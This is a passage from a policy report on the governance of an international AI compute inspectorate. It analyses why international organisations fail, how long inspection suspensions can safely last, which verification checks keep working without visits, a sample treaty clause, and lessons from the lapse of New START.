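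Security organisations were more likely to end than technical ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model implies that, leaving out mergers and replacements, a security organisation faced about 80 per cent more risk of ending at any given age than an economic one, while a technical organisation faced about half the economic one's risk. An AI inspectorate would be a technical body doing security work, so it is hard to know which group it would resemble. Each additional member was associated with about a 4 per cent lower risk of ending, though part of this may be because successful organisations attract members.

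A follow-up study, *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), found that wars and other large shocks often triggered these deaths, and that new, small or weakly centralised organisations were the most vulnerable. Between 1939 and 1949, organisations less than ten years old died at about twice the overall rate. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, a considerably lower death rate than that of minor ones. An AI inspectorate would be new, and under the November draft only two governments would run and fund it, so a crisis in its first decade would be especially dangerous.

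Governments often yield to a powerful member because they fear that it will leave. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* gives some reason to think they yield too readily. An organisation is more likely to die as the share of members leaving rises, but organisations tended to survive the departure of a region's dominant power, which often came back after reforms. This offers little reassurance about a body with two main members, because one departure would remove half of them.

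This research is more informative about organisations than about inspections. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data leave out bodies that other organisations create, such as UNMOVIC and the North Korea panel. They also count only whole organisations, so the WTO counts as alive even though its Appellate Body has no judges. By these definitions, none of the endings in the comparison above would count as a death. But she cites an earlier study that found that bodies created by other organisations died at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992. That finding, which comes from a larger sample than the cases here, gives some support for naming an inspectorate in the treaty.

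### The case for accountability

Inspectors can be wrong, and their mistakes can start a conflict. Later evidence has not clearly overturned any of the main findings of violation in these cases, but the investigation in Syria had some avoidable gaps. A government accused of a violation needs somewhere to challenge the accusation. Complaints of slow or careless management, which some of Bustani's critics alleged, also need somewhere to be heard, because a Director-General cannot be trusted to judge them alone.

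The alleged American spying through UNSCOM is the best evidence on the misuse of secrets. It supports giving oversight to somebody who cannot benefit from a leak, and a veto for each powerful member would not do that.

Mandates also expand. The Appellate Body went further on some questions than the United States believed it had agreed to, and the OPCW began naming attackers under a treaty that does not mention assigning blame. Many governments welcomed the OPCW's expansion and some disliked the Appellate Body's, which shows how much objections to expansion depend on whether a government likes the result. But the objections also rest on a principle that unelected officials should not be able to add indefinitely to the particular duties governments accepted.

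The most practical argument for override powers is that governments will not join without some control, and the Syrian investigation and the test ban treaty both give it some support. But this argument is easy to overuse. China got a stricter voting rule in the test ban treaty and has still not ratified it. Negotiators who weaken an inspectorate to win a state's signature may lose the inspections and still fail to bring that state into the agreement.

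### The case for independence

A government should not decide whether to investigate itself. Russia in effect did this when it voted on the North Korea panel, and the November draft would put the United States and China in the same position from the start. The IAEA's Board has largely avoided the problem, but its most powerful members have had little to fear from inspection. The chemical weapons treaty deals with the conflict of interest by excluding both the accuser and the accused from the decision, although nobody has tested the rule.

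Political control also lets governments choose when to act, as Russia and the United States both tried to do around the report on Khan Shaykhun. An inspectorate whose survival depends on a political vote can end up in disputes over its schedule instead of checking its evidence.

Even without a vote, officials who know that a council can dismiss them, cut their budget or close their office may avoid requests that would cause trouble. The tribunal in Bustani's case took this danger seriously, and the IAEA's long reluctance to demand another special inspection is consistent with it. But the investigators in Syria do not seem to have softened their report, even after Russia's first veto.

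Self-censorship by inspectors has the weakest direct evidence of any part of the argument for independence, and direct evidence of it would also be the hardest to find. A council may never have used its override power because it has exercised restraint, or because inspectors have learned not to propose inspections it would block. Telling these apart would take internal records of the inspections that staff considered and dropped, which inspectorates rarely publish.

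## Terms an AI agreement could use

IAEA inspectors found uranium at undeclared Iranian sites years after the work there had stopped. A training run leaves less evidence, because its owner can copy the finished model onto a storage device, delete the logs and put the chips back to ordinary work before inspectors return. An AI agreement therefore has to specify which activities are allowed in a data centre while inspectors are away.

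### How much training fits into a suspension

Suppose inspectors leave a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. Assume that each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly its rated speed for the 16-bit numbers often used in training. Assume also that the site achieves 40 per cent of this, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and that every chip works on the same model. The site then performs:

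100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

MIRI's drafts prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The site would reach that limit in about seven hours. In 30 days it could perform about 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the limit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The site could therefore complete about five runs of that size before the inspectors returned.

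| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Multiple of the limit in 14 days | Multiple of the limit in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 48 | 104 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 4.8 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 0.5 | 1 |
| 128 | 226 days | 0.06 | 0.13 |

These figures are rough. Scher and colleagues' estimates for small clusters imply about 2.5 times as much useful work per chip, which would cut the seven hours to less than three. If the site achieved only 20 per cent of its rated speed, it would need 14 hours. In either case, a suspension short enough to be harmless at the largest sites would end before the council finished debating it, so either some monitoring has to continue during a suspension or the chips have to stop running.

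### Which checks can continue without visits

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. States could start using these with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The other three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the technical methods until there is substantial further research.

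*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, is similarly cautious. It says that inspectors could count chips and install security cameras immediately, but that most other methods need years of research. The report argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology. This is encouraging if inspectors have full access, but it also means that an inspectorate set up soon would depend heavily on visits, which a council can easily suspend.

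Cameras could partly make up for visits lost during a suspension. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that the IAEA already houses cameras in containers that reveal tampering, and that UNSCOM watched Iraqi missile-engine test stands by remote camera. It treats remote checks as weaker than visits but useful after a visit has taken place. A camera that inspectors installed before a suspension could show that nobody had moved or rewired the chips, but not what the chips were computing.

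Electricity use gives a better indication. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection, such as whether a large cluster is running. It cannot yet reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often it raises false alarms. During a suspension, it would matter whether a site had secretly switched from inference, the running of finished models, to training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to detect this switch from the rhythm of training in the site's power use, at about 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current that feeds the chip itself, but its measurements come from an Nvidia H200 NVL chip on a test rig, which is a much easier test than a government with 100,000 chips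 and a reason to hide something.

Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from data such as power use, network traffic and chip activity, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The operators in those tests were not trying to deceive anyone. Ansari rates 20 methods and finds that those a treaty most needs are the least developed. Counting operations inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, also describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity.

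| Check | Can it continue while visits stop? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, examining cables, repairing equipment | No | Usable now |
| Challenge inspection of a suspected site | No | Usable now |
| Sealed cameras | Yes, once inspectors install them | Usable now |
| Electricity meters | Yes | Usable now to show that chips are off, but not to identify training reliably |
| Register of chips and their owners | Yes | Near-term |
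| Chip location, from how fast a chip answers a signal | Yes | Near-term |
| Stored fingerprints of network traffic | Yes, once inspectors install the device | Needs research |
| Rerunning samples of declared work from stored logs | Yes, on a computer both sides trust | Needs research |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Yes | Years away |

Stored records could be especially useful because inspectors can check them after a suspension ends. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which inspectors could later compare with the owner's account of what the cluster did. But late detection has limited value when a run takes seven hours. Ansari argues that monitoring equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence. During a suspension, that evidence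 also has to reach the inspectorate immediately, or inspectors will discover the tampering only after the model exists.

Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler way to keep a site safe. Inspectors could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between them. The slow links could carry the text that users send and receive but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in ordinary training. This probably needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. By the calculation above, a group of 128 could complete 6 per cent of a run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 14 days. But it could pass 10²², the level at which MIRI's drafts start to require approval, in a little over two days.

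Better training methods may weaken this safeguard. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers spread across continents. In one project, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The links between groups of computers would therefore have to be very slow, and inspectors would have to review the speed limit as methods improve.

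*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that none of these checks finds a data centre that its owner has not declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of an agreement to fail. They cite research by Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, that located the facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large sites and traced many more chips to their owners, so a proper search would locate more. Even so, a council should not be able to stop every visit at once, because a challenge inspection may be the only way to check a newly suspected site.

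### A sample clause

The clause below is original to this report. No government has proposed it, and it does not appear in any published draft. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation, and it assumes a council of 15 governments that includes the United States and China.

1. This agreement establishes the Inspectorate. Its mandate continues until the parties end it by amendment. Such an amendment requires four-fifths of the parties, including the United States and China.
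2. The Council reviews the Inspectorate's work every three years. The Inspectorate continues if the Council reaches no conclusion.
3. The Council may suspend visits to a named site, or visits by a named team, for up to 14 days. This requires three-quarters of the members entitled to vote. The Council publishes its reasons and each member's vote on the same day.
4. A member may not vote if the site is on its territory or belongs to one of its companies, if it requested the inspection, or if another party accuses it of receiving secrets from the inspectors.
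5. An independent panel investigates the complaint and reports within ten days. Visits resume automatically when the suspension expires. The Council may extend a suspension once, for up to 14 days, by the same majority.
6. During a suspension, all monitoring equipment stays on and the host preserves its logs. The host either switches off the site's chips or keeps them in isolated groups of no more than 128. If any monitoring equipment stops reporting for an hour, visits resume at once.
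7. If the Council does not adopt a budget, the previous budget continues, adjusted for prices and for the number of declared chips. The Inspectorate holds a reserve equal to one year's spending.
8. If the parties end the mandate, the Inspectorate continues its work for 12 months while it carries out a wind-down plan. It publishes a final report on unresolved questions, returns or destroys the hosts' secrets, and transfers its archive to a body named in the plan.

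The clause gives the United States and China a veto over closing the inspectorate, which they can use only to keep inspectors at work. Neither state can veto a suspension, so neither could keep inspections running to protect a leak, as the United States could have done with UNSCOM.

Members barred from voting are not counted when the majority is calculated, so a suspension takes 12 votes if all 15 members can vote, 11 of 14 if one cannot, and 10 of 13 if two cannot. The independent panel also settles in advance who decides whether inspectors exceeded their mandate. The rest of the agreement would need to provide for managed access, to protect secrets during visits, and set rules for appointing and dismissing the Director-General.

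The wind-down paragraph is meant to prevent a repeat of UNMOVIC's closure without a written final report.

### An inspector leaks a model

Suppose an inspector copies a Chinese company's model weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and gives them to an American intelligence agency. China asks the Council to suspend visits by that inspector's team. Neither China nor the United States may vote, so 10 of the other 13 members must agree. If they do, the team leaves, the panel investigates, and the Director-General has two weeks to assemble a new team.

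The suspension prevents further theft but cannot recover the weights. It is better never to give inspectors access to the weights, which they do not need to count chips, examine cables or read meters. Baker and colleagues recommend technology that lets inspectors check a claim without seeing the underlying data, but most of it still needs development.

The clause is hard on China in this case, because China is the victim but must still switch off or divide a large data centre until the suspension ends. This requirement discourages governments from inventing a leak to get rid of inspectors, but it might also discourage them from reporting a real one. The Council could reduce the burden by setting a shorter suspension and having a replacement team ready.

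A leak from equipment, as allegedly happened with UNSCOM's camera system, would be a worse problem than a leak from a person, because the sixth paragraph of the clause would keep the compromised device connected. The panel therefore needs the power to disconnect suspect equipment immediately, provided the chips that equipment covered stay off until a replacement is working. Jointly inspecting every device before installation would make such leaks less likely.

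### A council member faces an adverse finding

Suppose the inspectors report that an American company trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit. The United States wants to stop further visits to the site and claims that the inspectors misread the records.

The United States cannot vote, so it needs 11 of the other 14 members to support a suspension, and any four can block one by withholding support. Even if the suspension passes, the finding stands and visits resume within 28 days. The United States cannot end the inspectorate by blocking the three-year review or the next budget. It can give the panel evidence of a mistake, and if the panel agrees, the inspectorate should publish a correction.

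American influence would still matter, because allies might vote for a suspension, particularly if the United States threatened to withhold its contribution. The reserve would give the inspectorate time to find other money, but losing half its income would force it to shrink within a couple of years unless other governments paid more. The United States could also lock inspectors out of the data centre, though this would clearly breach the agreement.

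The finding would probably survive, which matters most to other governments. They would know that the company had exceeded the limit and that the United States had tried to stop the inspectors from returning.

### The council is deadlocked

In a third case, seven members think the inspectors are biased and eight support them. Neither side has the 12 votes, three-quarters of the Council, needed for a general decision, and members cannot agree on a budget. Visits continue, and last year's budget rolls over.

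The clause links the fallback budget to the number of declared chips as well as to inflation. If the budget rose only with inflation and the number of chips doubled, the inspectorate would have half as much money for each chip in real terms. Governments might resist an automatic increase, so a cap on the yearly rise would be a reasonable compromise.

A long deadlock would still do damage. The Council might be unable to lower the training limit as methods improved, leaving inspectors to enforce an outdated one. A host with a real complaint could also fail to get a suspension because too many members sided with the other party. The Director-General could then replace the inspectors, but if the Director-General were part of the problem, the host would have to rely on the panel and the rules for dismissal. These are serious problems, but under the opposite default, any four of the 15 members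 could end inspections by refusing to renew them.

### Would the United States and China join without a veto?

The main objection to this clause is that neither government would accept it. Both have long insisted on a veto in the Security Council and are wary of foreign access to their technology. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that even talks between them on AI safety are vulnerable to concerns about access and verification.

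Belfield proposes making access to advanced AI chips conditional on accepting inspection. This could interest many smaller countries, as well as China, whose access to American-designed chips the United States restricts. It would do little to persuade the United States, which already has the chips.

Governments may also prefer a smaller agreement to an intrusive one. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which needed intrusive verification (War on the Rocks). The treaty stopped its parties from testing in the atmosphere, but they went on testing underground for decades. A similar AI agreement might require large data centres to log their use but leave out the visits needed to check the logs. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a more modest arrangement, in which the two governments share selected information about emerging threats and how to detect dangerous capabilities. Both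 approaches might be worth having, but they could not reassure a government that expected its rival to cheat.

If both governments insist on a way to protect themselves, there are three main options. A full veto, as in MIRI's November draft, lets either government permanently block a visit or decision. A delaying veto lets either government postpone the visit or decision for a fixed time, such as 72 hours, after which it goes ahead unless a large majority of the council objects. Britain's House of Lords has a similar power to delay most legislation. Under parallel national verification, each government uses its own inspectors and intelligence agencies to check on the other.

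| | Full veto | Delaying veto | Parallel national verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one state can do alone | Stop a visit permanently | Postpone a visit for 72 hours | Refuse the other state's inspectors |
| Possible training meanwhile at a site with 100,000 H100s | No fixed maximum | Ten times the limit, unless the chips are off or in isolated groups | No fixed maximum |
| What the rival still has | Its own intelligence | The inspectorate, after the delay | Its own intelligence |
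| What other countries can rely on | Only findings that both states allow | The inspectorate's reports | Whichever government they believe |

A delaying veto would work only if it triggered the same precautions as a suspension, since 72 hours is long enough for ten training runs at the limit. With those precautions, a government could remove papers, consult its lawyers and argue its case without gaining time to train a model. The agreement would have to limit how often a state could use the veto, perhaps to twice a year, to prevent back-to-back delays.

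### How one of two parties stopped New START

New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It relied on parallel national verification and had no independent inspectorate. American and Russian officials inspected each other's bases, with eighteen visits a year before the pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The two governments also exchanged data and met in a joint commission at least twice a year.

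The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that the United States and Russia suspended New START inspections by mutual agreement in 2020 because of Covid-19. When the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, Russia was able to prolong the suspension on its own by refusing.

Russia's Foreign Ministry complained that the West had banned flights carrying its inspectors and that visa and payment problems made it impossible to inspect American bases, according to the state news agency TASS. If so, Russia had a fair complaint about unequal access. An AI agreement should exempt inspectors' travel and payments from sanctions so that a political dispute cannot give one side an advantage or an excuse to stop inspections. But these practical problems do not fully explain why President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. He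 also demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France take part in arms control talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

Russia stopped sharing data but promised to observe the main limits. The United States called the suspension unlawful and responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* says that the United States detected no Russian breakout from the limits, but that three consecutive State Department reports said the country could not confirm, without inspections, that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit.

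New START allowed only one extension, of five years, and the two governments used it in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year after they expired. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The next day, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that both sides wanted to start new negotiations soon. But in late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet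 Sputnik, reported that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

Each party could therefore damage New START in its own way. Russia ended the inspections by refusing to restart them, and the United States let the informal offer lapse by not answering it. An independent inspectorate might have kept reporting to both governments and the rest of the world if its funding and mandate had not depended on Russian consent, but it would not have forced Russia to open its bases.

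National intelligence would also be less useful for monitoring AI than it was for monitoring nuclear forces. Satellites can find missile silos, but New START needed inspections to count the warheads on each missile. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are being used for. The United States could tolerate some uncertainty about warheads because it had a large arsenal. A government would probably tolerate much less if it believed that a single secret training run could give its rival a decisive advantage. MIRI's November draft would improve on New START by giving both governments the inspectorate's raw data, but either government could stop providing that data, as Russia did under New START.

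The most realistic compromise is probably a delaying veto, with national verification as a backup. If the United States and China won't accept that at first, they could begin with a full veto over visits to a few declared sites and learn whether the inspectors protect their secrets. Scher and colleagues also favour reaching their full agreement in stages. If the countries start this way, the treaty should fix the date on which the full veto becomes a delaying one. Otherwise each government would later have to vote to give up its own veto, and a government with something to hide would refuse.
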